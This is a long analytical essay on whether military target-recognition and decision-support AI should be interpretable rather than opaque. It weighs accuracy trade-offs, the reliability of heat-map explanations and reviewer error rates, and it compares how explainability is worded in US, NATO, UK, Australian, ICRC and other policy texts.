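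*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) interprets Rudin as saying that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but take more specialist labour to build. Rudin accepts this, arguing that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. That seems even more true of weapons than of parole.

Extra work doesn't always make an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one, though. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model with an interpretable one that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The opaque model scored 0.917 and the interpretable one 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. That is a small but real loss of accuracy. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application where a fully opaque model is necessary.

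Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also proposes a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule would help weapons reviewers, who must otherwise rely on the developer's claim about how much accuracy an interpretable classifier would lose, even though the developer may never have tried to build one.

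### The husky and the flute

Rudin also complains that post hoc explanations mislead people. One of her figures shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two almost identical heat maps, one marking the evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky and the other marking the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

Heat maps mark areas of an image without showing how the network used them, and they tend to highlight edges whatever the label. A network that was always wrong could therefore produce equally convincing maps. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. An armed force could avoid this by also asking for the map for the second-ranked label. If the maps for "armoured carrier" and "bus" look alike, they give an analyst no reason to prefer either label.

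Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original model, the model would be unnecessary. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an analyst looking at a single vehicle can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Matching a recogniser's outputs isn't enough to make an explanation faithful either. If a recogniser relies on tracks, and every tracked vehicle in a set of pictures is green, an explanation that cites colour could predict all the labels on those pictures without identifying what the recogniser relies on. An engineer who believed the explanation would expect repainting the vehicles to change the labels, but it wouldn't.

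Different heat-map methods can also give different results for the same model. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts before choosing a label. They measured the share of the heat for a concept that fell on the right part of the picture, such as a bird's wing for a concept about wings. For one model, the share was 28 per cent with a common method called Grad-CAM, 65 per cent with a variant of it, and 22 per cent with a third method. An engineer who tried only the variant would conclude that the model mostly used the right evidence, but she would conclude that it mostly did not if she had tried only one of the others.

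An explanation that is wrong in places can still be useful. Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and had no medical meaning. She accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that a predictor derived from the explanations did almost as well as the opaque model, and concludes that its results lean against Rudin. But good prediction is a weaker property than faithfulness, as the example of the green vehicles shows.

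Her argument is therefore strongest against giving an analyst a post hoc explanation of how the model classified one vehicle. It is weaker in the laboratory, where an engineer can compare thousands of explanations and test any suspicion by changing the image and running the model again.

### Images and radar

A target classifier mostly works on pictures or sensor data, where the trade-off is most plausible. For images, Rudin suggests a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might match a bird's throat to the throat of a known sparrow, for example. The label comes from a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the computation. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, finds that several later studies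 also report comparable accuracy, though with more complicated design and training.

Concept bottleneck models have a more mixed record. Alshami and colleagues compared several of them with an ordinary opaque network on three sets of pictures. Some pass on each concept as a graded score, and others reduce it to a yes or no. The table gives the percentage of pictures each kind classified correctly.

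| Pictures | Opaque network | Graded concepts | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |

The graded models do much better on the last two sets, but partly because of what researchers call leakage, where scores carry information that the named concepts don't express. The difference between 0.83 and 0.86 for "turret" means nothing to an analyst, yet it can carry information about the type of vehicle. Yes-or-no models showed almost no leakage. Their accuracy collapsed on PartImageNet mostly because the vocabulary has only 40 concepts for 158 classes of object. Even a model that received the correct concepts got only about 12 per cent right. A military designer would have to find words for everything that distinguishes one vehicle from another, which may not be possible.

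The bird results support Rudin less clearly than they first appear to. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each picture. The best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while widely used concept models score over 70. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling, but most of the difference seems to come from something other than the concepts. When the researchers restricted a network to small patches of the picture, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Without that restriction, a network can recognise the species from the whole bird and then score the concepts that such birds usually have.

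A classifier that did this with vehicles would recognise a tank by its outline and report a turret because tanks have turrets. The analyst would take the turret as evidence for the label, although the classifier had inferred the turret from the label. Restricting the network to patches didn't fully solve the problem, because some models then inferred the bird's wings and tail from its head.

*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reduced the accuracy gap between concept-based and opaque models to between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent. It also found that a model still classified pictures well when its concepts were 512 random words. Adding a side channel that carries extra information past the concepts can also close the gap, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction then no longer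 depends on anything a person can read.

The best recent result comes from *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Its method finds visual patterns automatically, keeps the ones a task needs, and then names them. On six image datasets, its accuracy came within 0.4 percentage points of the opaque model's on average, using about 145 concepts. The network that detects the patterns is still opaque, and if the opaque model relied on an irrelevant cue, the new one will copy it. Stammer and colleagues argue that people should spot such a cue more easily in a short list of named concepts, but they still want a person to check the names.

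How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on how much we demand of its explanation. An opaque network that ends in a readable list of concepts now loses almost no accuracy on some tasks, but a model that must use only what the words on the list mean can lose a great deal.

Radar may be an easier case because physics already describes targets in terms people can understand. Synthetic aperture radar forms images from echoes, and metal objects reflect it much as a few simple shapes would, such as cylinders, edges and plates that meet at a corner. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's internal features into components like these and uses a single layer to weigh them. The recogniser got 99.96 per cent right on MSTAR, a US military collection of radar images of ten vehicle types. On six classes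 of ship it got 85.1 per cent right, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best competing method. Other parts of the design probably contributed to so large a lead, but interpretability evidently didn't prevent the recogniser from outperforming its competitors.

### With and without a reviewer

Accuracy figures like these measure only the classifier. In a decision-support system, a person checks the output, so the relevant measure is the number of errors left after that check.

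Take an invented example. An opaque classifier is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and an interpretable one in 8 per cent. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. If the classifier's error rate is *e*, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term counts the errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose *f* is 1 per cent with either classifier. She catches 10 per cent of the classifier's errors with the opaque one, which gives her little information to judge a label by. She might catch 50 per cent with the interpretable one, because she can see what the label is based on.

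| | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 5.00% | 8.00% |
| Reviewer catches 10% of opaque errors, 50% of interpretable | 5.45% | 4.92% |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors with either | 5.45% | 8.12% |

The less accurate classifier does better in the second row because its explanations help the reviewer enough to make up for its extra mistakes. In the third row, the explanations only reassure her, and it does much worse. It outperforms the opaque classifier only if *c* is above about 43 per cent. Explanations did not reliably help people catch errors in the experiments described earlier, so an armed force would have to measure *c* with its own analysts before relying on such a figure.

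The result is even more sensitive to *f*. The interpretable classifier is correct on 92 per cent of outputs, so each extra percentage point of *f* adds 0.92 points to the final error, while each extra point of *c* removes only 0.08. If the explanations made the reviewer suspicious enough to overturn 1.6 per cent of correct outputs instead of 1 per cent, the interpretable classifier would lose its advantage.

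The opaque classifier does better without its reviewer. In a thousand cases, she catches 5 of its 50 errors but changes 9 or 10 correct outputs to wrong ones. The interpretable classifier's error rate of 4.92 per cent is barely better than the 5 per cent that the opaque one achieves with nobody checking it. An armed force might dispense with the reviewer if it cared only about the error rate, but it has other reasons to keep her, since somebody has to judge proportionality.

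A munition that has lost its radio link belongs in the first row of the table, because nobody can use an explanation to catch an error during the attack. The interpretable classifier would then make 30 more mistakes per thousand cases than the opaque one, with no benefit from its explanations. The same armed force could therefore reasonably want the interpretable classifier for its analysts and the opaque one for its munitions, while caring equally about civilians in both cases.

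### Which mistakes, and where

This calculation counts all errors equally, but some are worse than others. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system can be more ethical despite striking targets less reliably, if it is less reliable because its designers built in safeguards for civilians.

Suppose the invented example has 200 military vehicles and 800 civilian ones. In its 50 mistakes, the opaque classifier labels 40 civilian vehicles as military and misses 10 military ones. In its 80 mistakes, the interpretable classifier labels 10 civilian vehicles as military and misses 70 military ones. A munition that attacks whatever is labelled military would attack 40 civilian vehicles if it used the opaque classifier and 10 if it used the interpretable one.

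A missed tank may go on to kill people. But if attacking a civilian vehicle is *w* times as bad as missing a military one, the opaque classifier's mistakes add up to 10 + 40*w* and the interpretable one's to 70 + 10*w*. The interpretable classifier is better whenever *w* is more than 2, even with no reviewer.

Engineers could respond by raising the opaque classifier's threshold for labelling a vehicle military until it also mislabelled only 10 civilian vehicles. It might still miss fewer than 70 military ones. A fair test would set both classifiers to mislabel civilian vehicles at the same rate and then count the military vehicles each one misses.

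The kind of error also affects what a reviewer can correct. If she sees only the vehicles that the software has flagged, she can reject a false alarm, but she won't notice a missed tank unless she watches all the footage. If 70 of the 80 errors are misses, she could catch at most the other 10, or 12.5 per cent. Even if she stopped every attack on a civilian vehicle, the interpretable classifier would still leave more total errors than the alternative.

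A classifier can also score well overall while getting every example of one class wrong. When the ship recogniser built by Wang and colleagues scored 85.1 per cent overall, it identified only 31.4 per cent of the fishing vessels and none of the 165 ships labelled "general cargo". Those two classes made up a small part of the test, so the errors had little effect on the overall score.

A classifier's accuracy can also differ between the test and the field. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), networks have scored near 99 per cent on MSTAR for several years under the standard test, in which the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 in the test images. The ground around the vehicles is much the same in both. In one earlier experiment, blanking out the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much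 as blanking out the vehicle, which cut it to 27 per cent.

Some of that drop may have come from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, reached a similar diagnosis with a different method. They used Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to measure how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to each label. Networks were using the ground because it happened to correlate with the type of vehicle in this collection, a correlation that may not hold where an army fights.

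This could reverse the choice for an autonomous weapon. Suppose the hypothetical opaque classifier relies on the ground, and its error rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent in new terrain, while the interpretable classifier's rises from 8 to 10. The interpretable classifier is then the better one for a munition too. But an interpretable model can also rely on the ground, as the bird results show, so it needs to be tested for this.

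The radar example also suggests how a munition could keep the more accurate classifier. Li and colleagues used a post hoc method to find the problem in opaque networks, and researchers have since tried to correct it, for instance by training networks on vehicles cut out of their background or pasted onto other backgrounds. If the correction works, the weapon can carry an opaque classifier that no longer depends on the ground, and nobody needs an explanation during the attack. The danger is that the classifier relies on a cue that the explanation misses and nobody thinks to test for, though field trials may catch some of these cues.

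A classifier can also combine the two kinds of model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrids in which a simple model decides the easy cases and passes the hard ones to an opaque model. As the simple model passes on more cases, the hybrid becomes more accurate, but people can follow fewer of its decisions. This would frustrate an analyst, who would get readable reasons for the obvious tanks and none for the doubtful ones. Designers of a munition could leave out the opaque model, so that the weapon attacked only when the simple model could decide. The weapon would miss more military vehicles, but its builders could read the rule behind every attack.

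## What defence ministries, NATO, the Red Cross and the UN ask for

Defence ministries and international bodies have mostly written principles, using terms such as "traceable", "understandable" and "explainable" that they rarely define. The principles are worded similarly but apply to different people and different systems, and few include a test that a system could fail. An official who has to approve one of these classifiers will find no rule for how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

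### The American wording

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reprints them. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" and can audit the methods, data sources and documentation. The principle applies to the development and use of all the department's AI, including decision support.

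The name "traceability" is slightly misleading, because the word usually means being able to reconstruct what led to an outcome. This principle is mostly about understanding a system in general, and it doesn't require an explanation of any single output. An analyst could satisfy it by knowing what footage engineers used to train the vehicle recogniser, how they tested it and where it performed poorly, even if she couldn't say why it marked a particular vehicle.

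The analyst may not even need to know that much, because the department doesn't define "relevant personnel". In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart and colleagues from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB summarise the principle as a demand on "technical experts". If they are right, the analyst doesn't have to understand the technology herself.

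The department added the word "explainable" to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Designers must now choose technology and data that are open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". In his annotations to the new text, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the 2012 version had no such clause, and connects the clause with the rise of deep neural networks (Scharre, 2023). He adds that the clause follows the 2020 principles, although the word "explainable" doesn't appear in them.

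The clause requires that personnel can explain the technology, but not that the technology produce explanations for them. An engineer at a depot who can explain the recogniser well might be enough. The directive separately requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, that make clear which actions are hers and which are the system's, that report the system's status, and that let her switch functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

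None of this requires a weapon to show its operator why it chose a target. That omission is sensible for a munition out of radio contact, but less so for weapons whose operators choose each target from a machine's suggestions, and the directive covers those too.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. If engineers install the recogniser in a munition that selects its own targets, the explainability clause applies. It also applies if the recogniser is part of a weapon and points out vehicles to a gunner, because the department counts that as a semi-autonomous weapon. But if an intelligence unit runs the same recogniser as separate software, only the 2020 principles cover it, even when the unit's detections end up on a list of targets.

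Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The reviewers' checklists don't contain the word "explainable". Before fielding, the officials verify that trained operators can understand the controls, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that its use of AI is consistent with the 2020 principles. A weapon could probably pass both reviews without anyone asking whether the relevant personnel can explain it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need, though the waiver doesn't cover the explainability clause.

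People outside the Pentagon can't tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 version required. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he couldn't comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret.

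### What remains of it in late 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. In one paragraph he gives "Responsible AI" a different meaning. The department is to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and use models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth doesn't mention the 2020 principles, but he orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

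Hegseth didn't repeal the principles, and the directive that reprints them stayed in place, so the headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) overstates the formal change. In practice, though, several of his orders make the principles harder to apply. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which gives relevant personnel at most a month to gain an appropriate understanding of each one. He tells officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. He also sets up a board that can waive any requirement not found in a statute, which presumably covers both the principles and the directive, since they are departmental policy. His reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

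The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which President Trump signed in June for all the national security agencies, asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. Explanations may help with both, but neither requires them. For example, an engineer can steer a model by retraining it until its outputs improve, without finding out why they improved.

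Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the memorandum as a sign of a more cautious government. This is partly right, because Trump orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and holds commanders accountable for its lawful use, which is a change of tone from January. But his aims don't include explainability or traceability.

The memorandum also orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which made it due by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. The 2023 clause may therefore change. An update could drop the word "explainable" without contradicting the memorandum's four aims.

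### What America's allies ask for

In 2021, NATO made "explainability and traceability" one of its principles of responsible use for AI. Under this principle, applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO, its member states or both should verify that they are. The principle covers decision support as well as weapons. It is a political commitment, so a member that fields an opaque system breaks no law by doing so. NATO also doesn't specify who has to understand the application, which matters because designers and operators need to understand very different things.

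Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its corresponding principle "understanding". Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways for them to do so. The ministry concedes that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and for these it accepts an audit of the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible. This is a large concession, because testers can audit outputs without knowing how the system produces them.

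British guidance is more specific about decision support. In *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, an AI system recommends actions to a commander. In one possible disaster, the commander orders an urgent strike on the system's advice, but its data about civilian movements are flawed. The strike kills many civilians and fails to achieve its aim. According to the training case, the developers should have made the system highlight its uncertainties, give a clear rationale and offer alternative courses of action.

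Of these, highlighting the uncertainty would probably have helped the commander most. A rationale based on the flawed data could have been clear and still wrong. With a warning that the data on civilians were, say, twelve hours old, he would have known what to check. The training case is only meant to start discussion and doesn't replace the ethical risk assessment that JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI, requires.

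Australia's best-known guidance, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. The report states that it records the participants' views, not government policy. It treats explainability as part of traceability. When something goes wrong, an organisation should be able to "rewind" the decision to see what happened, and auditors should be able to understand the records. The participants also wanted the evidence to be technically transparent to experts and explainable to others with a stake in the system, such as citizens.

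Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no shared definition of a sufficient explanation. They accept that parts of an AI's decisions may stay opaque, as parts of human decisions do, and leave the required level of explanation to whoever certifies or buys the system. This makes somebody responsible for setting the level, but it also lets a buyer who badly wants the system decide how well people must understand it.

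### Rules for weapons and talks about advice

The ICRC goes further than any of these governments. In 2021 it recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those designed or used so that their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. It considers such weapons indiscriminate, so the ban would partly spell out what the law of war already implies.

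The ICRC's wording concerns a weapon's *effects*, which are broader than its outputs. If a munition uses a neural network to recognise targets, someone would have to know beforehand which objects the munition will strike on a certain road at a certain hour, as well as why the network gave an image a high score.

The word "and" is also ambiguous. The ban could apply to any weapon that fails at least one of the three tests (being understood, predicted and explained), or only to weapons that fail all three. A munition whose crew can predict its behaviour very well but can't explain it would be illegal under the first reading and legal under the second. The first reading fits the grammar better, since a weapon that nobody can explain is one that people cannot understand, predict and explain. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who thinks, as Wood does, that a crew needs predictability most.

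Governments have been less demanding when they meet. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 with a general call to action. The more specific blueprint from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, calls for relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace the *outputs* of military AI. This is closer to what the analyst needs than anything in the American principles, and it applies to both decision support and weapons. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, but it isn't binding, and no one checks whether they follow it.

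The UN now discusses decision support and autonomous weapons separately. General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, covers military AI in general and led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. For those talks, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes recommendations on AI that supports decisions about the use of force. It leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty.

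Human Rights Watch joins a call by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states take several steps, including requiring predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all systems. The call sets no threshold for any of these. Most neural networks could never meet the explainability requirement if an operator must be able to follow the system's whole computation, but almost all already meet it if any plausible account is enough.

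The organisation is more precise about why operators may not understand a system. The model's workings may be opaque, operators may lack information about the data, or they may be unable to follow how sensors, classifiers and screens affect one another. Secrecy, poor documentation, and too little training or time can also limit what they know. Methods like LIME and heat maps address only the opacity of the model. An analyst with an excellent heat map may still not know that the recogniser was never trained on images of vehicles in snow, because the supplier treats its training data as a trade secret.

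Governments are closer to agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The group's mandate is to work out elements of an agreement without deciding its legal form in advance. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules, but left open whether these would be legally binding, which the United States and Russia have both resisted. Through this process, the ICRC's wording could still become law, become a recommendation, or be dropped.

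Even the best result in Geneva would not regulate the recogniser when an intelligence unit uses it, and there it may influence far more attacks than it would inside a munition. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Who must understand | When | Which systems | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Relevant personnel | Development and use | All the department's AI | No separate check; weapons reviewers consider them |
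| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Relevant personnel; operators for the controls | Design, testing and training | Weapons | Testers, and senior officials for some weapons |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Not specified | Development and use | All AI in defence | NATO or its members |
| British policy, 2022 | Relevant individuals | From design onwards | All AI in defence | Project teams and the people formally responsible |
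| Australian workshop, 2020 | Auditors, experts and others affected | Whole life of the system | All AI in defence | Whoever certifies or buys |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Not specified | Design and use | Autonomous weapons | Nobody, unless states adopt it |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Relevant personnel | Mainly in use | All military AI | Nobody |
| Stop Killer Robots' call, 2026 | Not specified | Before the moratorium ends | All systems | Nobody, unless states adopt it |

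### From a principle to a design: Athena AI

The Australian workshop's organisers drew up three tools to help engineers turn principles into something they can build. The first is a checklist on which developers explain which decisions the AI will support, how it works with its operators and how they will test it. The second is a table of ethical risks, with an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each. The third, for larger projects with serious risks, is a full plan for legal and ethical assurance, which the contractor must write and the buyer can also use in its weapons review.

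Such methods are meant for systems like Athena AI, Australian decision-support software that looks for people and objects in images and points out those that the law protects, such as hospitals. A case study by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), also called *A method for ethical AI in defence*, describes Athena AI as an industry-led, government-funded project that made ethics part of the design.

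There is a good case for building software like this. Devitt and colleagues recall the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their positions and displayed protective signs, but the attackers mistook them for military targets. Software that spotted a red crescent on a roof could warn people before they made the same mistake.

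For a detector of this kind, the principle might lead to an entry in the risk table for missing a faded red cross on a dusty tent. The entry would require engineers to test the detector on dirty, shaded and partly hidden symbols, and a named person to report the results by a set date. A box drawn around the symbol on the screen would be enough explanation, because the operator can see for herself whether it contains a cross and doesn't need to know how the network found it.

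A result is much harder to explain when the detector finds nothing, because there is no place to draw a box. An operator in a hurry may take the empty screen as permission to attack. It would be useful to require the software to show which parts of the image it couldn't examine properly and how small a symbol it can reliably detect. Another problem is deceit. Devitt and colleagues warn that fighters have misused protected emblems, for example by turning ambulances into car bombs. A box around a red cross shows why the software marked a vehicle as protected, but it can't show whether the cross is genuine.

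### From a principle to a design: the whaling boat

Anneken and colleagues go into more detail, using three imagined missions for decision-support systems. Their version of traceability combines explanations of the AI's results, a click from the user to confirm each step, and a log of everything the system showed and the user did.

In the first mission, an officer on a submarine watches the surface through a periscope camera. The software finds three vessels and labels two of them civilian. It can't decide about the third, so a warning appears. Then:

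1. The officer clicks a button to show that he has seen the warning, and the software records the click.
2. The screen shows one heat map for the military label and one for the civilian label.
3. The military map highlights the bow, so he zooms in on it and sees a harpoon for hunting whales.
4. He concludes that it is a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

This design is good because the map directs the officer to something he can check with his own eyes. Showing both maps also addresses Rudin's complaint that the maps for a husky and a flute looked nearly the same. Here the maps differ, because the civilian one highlights the rigging.

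To show that the idea was feasible, Anneken and colleagues ran a real photograph of a whaling ship through a classifier with 20 classes of vessel. "Training ship", which they count as fairly civilian, scored 28 per cent, and "patrol boat" scored 20. They conclude that the result is too close to call. But if the scores add up to 100, the other 18 classes share 52 per cent, more than the top two together. The classes come from a database of fighting ships, so much of that 52 per cent may belong to warships. In that case the military classes have the higher combined score, and an officer whose screen compares only the two highest scores would not see this.

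The design also relies on the classifier being unsure. If it had called the whaling boat a patrol boat with 95 per cent confidence, the officer would have seen no warning and had less reason to open the heat maps, even though confident mistakes are the ones he most needs help with. The engineers chose the photograph to suit the story and report no trial with real officers, so their paper shows that such a screen is possible but not that it improves decisions.

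The clicks are the weakest part. An inquiry could use them to blame the officer, but they prove only that he pressed a button, not that he understood anything. In the same time, the software could ask him what he thinks the vessel is before showing its own label, which the Oregon State experiments on after-action review suggest would be more useful. The log would then contain two independent judgements.

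"Traceable" means less by the third mission, in which a chat assistant tells an operator whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on a particular vehicle. The engineers suggest building the assistant partly on a language model and acknowledge that such models lack interpretability. Traceability now consists mainly of reports, map overlays and an archive of the conversation, which record what the assistant told the operator but not why it gave that answer.

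### Whether a system can fail to be "explainable"

All these texts are open to the objection that "explainable" is so vague that no system could fail to meet it. Human Rights Watch makes a similar complaint about "responsibility" in the REAIM texts and other declarations. It calls the language imprecise and fears it obscures the duties states already have.

Suppose a supplier offers a recogniser whose heat maps look almost the same whatever label it gives. The heat maps explain nothing, so a reviewer wants to reject the recogniser. She can't use the American principle to do so if the supplier's documentation is in order. Under Directive 3000.09, an engineer could tell her that the recogniser is a neural network that learned from 200,000 labelled pictures to tell vehicles apart. This is true, and the department hasn't ruled it out as an explanation. In Britain, an audit of the outputs might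 satisfy the people responsible. So the objection seems right about the current texts.

The usual argument for vague demands, and a serious one, is that they can fit more uses than precise ones would. If the Pentagon had required a heat map in 2023, suppliers would have had to add one even to munitions that nobody can watch in flight. Analysts would have received maps that may make them more likely to accept wrong labels.

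But the reply only works if somebody later makes the demand precise for each use. The Department of Defense evidently saw this, because the directive instructs its research and AI offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the ethical principles. For the recogniser, such requirements might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- **In the analyst's software:** in trials with the unit's own analysts, the explanations must raise the share of wrong labels they catch from 10 to at least 50 per cent, while they overturn no more than 1 per cent of correct ones.
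- **In the munition:** before each trial, the assessors write down what it will attack, and they must be right 95 times out of 100 in every kind of terrain where commanders may use it. Whenever it attacks the wrong object, engineers must find the cause, and confirm it by changing the scene and repeating the trial.

A system can clearly fail either of these tests. Both are reasonable ways to apply the same vague clause, but they have almost nothing in common. The first measures whether a person makes better decisions with the explanation, while the second measures whether people understood the weapon before it flew and can find out afterwards why it went wrong.

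Missiles often fail reliability tests, even though "reliable" is also a vague word, because armed forces have long experience of deciding how often a missile must work. Lawyers have similarly set limits on what counts as "feasible" precautions. As Human Rights Watch notes, what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but the term still has limits. Those limits developed partly because people could argue in public about real attacks. They can't do this for "explainable" as long as governments keep their reviews secret, and the requirement may well become a formality. A ministry could change that without revealing how its weapons work, by publishing the pass mark for each kind of use and the number of systems that fell short.

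## The argument that fully opaque weapons are unlawful and wrong

The ICRC wants a new rule against autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Some lawyers think the law of war already rules out the most opaque ones. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, make the case at length. They write mainly about machines that act physically in the world, and set aside cyberweapons and software that supports or replaces tactical decisions. Their argument therefore covers the munition, but someone would have to extend it to cover the analyst's software. It goes roughly like this:

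1. Armed forces want weapons that can do complicated tasks in complicated surroundings.
2. Weapons can do this well only with machine learning, which tends to make them opaque.
3. People can't properly foresee what an opaque weapon will do, or explain afterwards why it did it.
4. The law of war imposes duties that nobody can carry out without foresight and explanation.
5. So a state that uses a fully opaque weapon can't fully comply with the law.

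Step 3 is the most doubtful, because a system can be opaque and still predictable.

### Why weapons become opaque

Armed forces automate weapons partly for speed and partly to avoid relying on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A weapon that needs no link is most useful in territory the enemy holds, where maps may be poor, civilians are all around, and some people are trying to fool it. Automation has so far worked best in easier places. For example, Israel let its Guardium ground vehicle drive itself only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and changed little.

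Programmers can't write rules for a weapon in a hostile city because they can't list everything it might meet or every way the enemy might adapt, and often they can't say how they would recognise a threat themselves. Kwik and Van Engers borrow a comparison with riding a bicycle, which people learn by trying because nobody can put it into words. Engineers therefore train a model on examples, but they can't tell how the resulting model reaches its outputs.

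A weapon can be opaque as a whole even if people can follow each of its parts. The software that steers the munition and saves fuel also determines which vehicles pass in front of its camera, so part of the reason the munition hit one vehicle and not another may be that it turned left. A weapon is even harder to predict if it keeps learning in the field or varies its behaviour at random so that enemies can't exploit a pattern.

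Rudin would dispute step 2, since she denies that accurate models have to be opaque. But the legal argument doesn't depend on step 2, which explains why states will be tempted to use opaque weapons. If a readable model would work equally well, states have less excuse for using an opaque one.

### Duties before, during and after adoption

Before a state adopts a weapon, it has to know that the weapon isn't indiscriminate. Soldiers must be able to direct it at a particular military target and control its effects. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check this in a weapons review, but indiscriminate weapons are illegal for all states. Kwik and Van Engers hold that operators must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour very accurately, and that the weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably.

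A reviewer who has only test results can't easily tell whether an opaque weapon meets that standard, because real conditions may differ from the tests and nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation helps by showing her how the weapon reaches its outputs, and it also lets her approve a weapon with limits. For example, if engineers find that the recogniser relies on the ground around a vehicle, she can allow the munition in the desert where they tested it and forbid it in snow.

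Kwik and Van Engers accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy. A single malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. They urge states to consider what numerical standard of reliability opaque AI should meet, but don't propose one.

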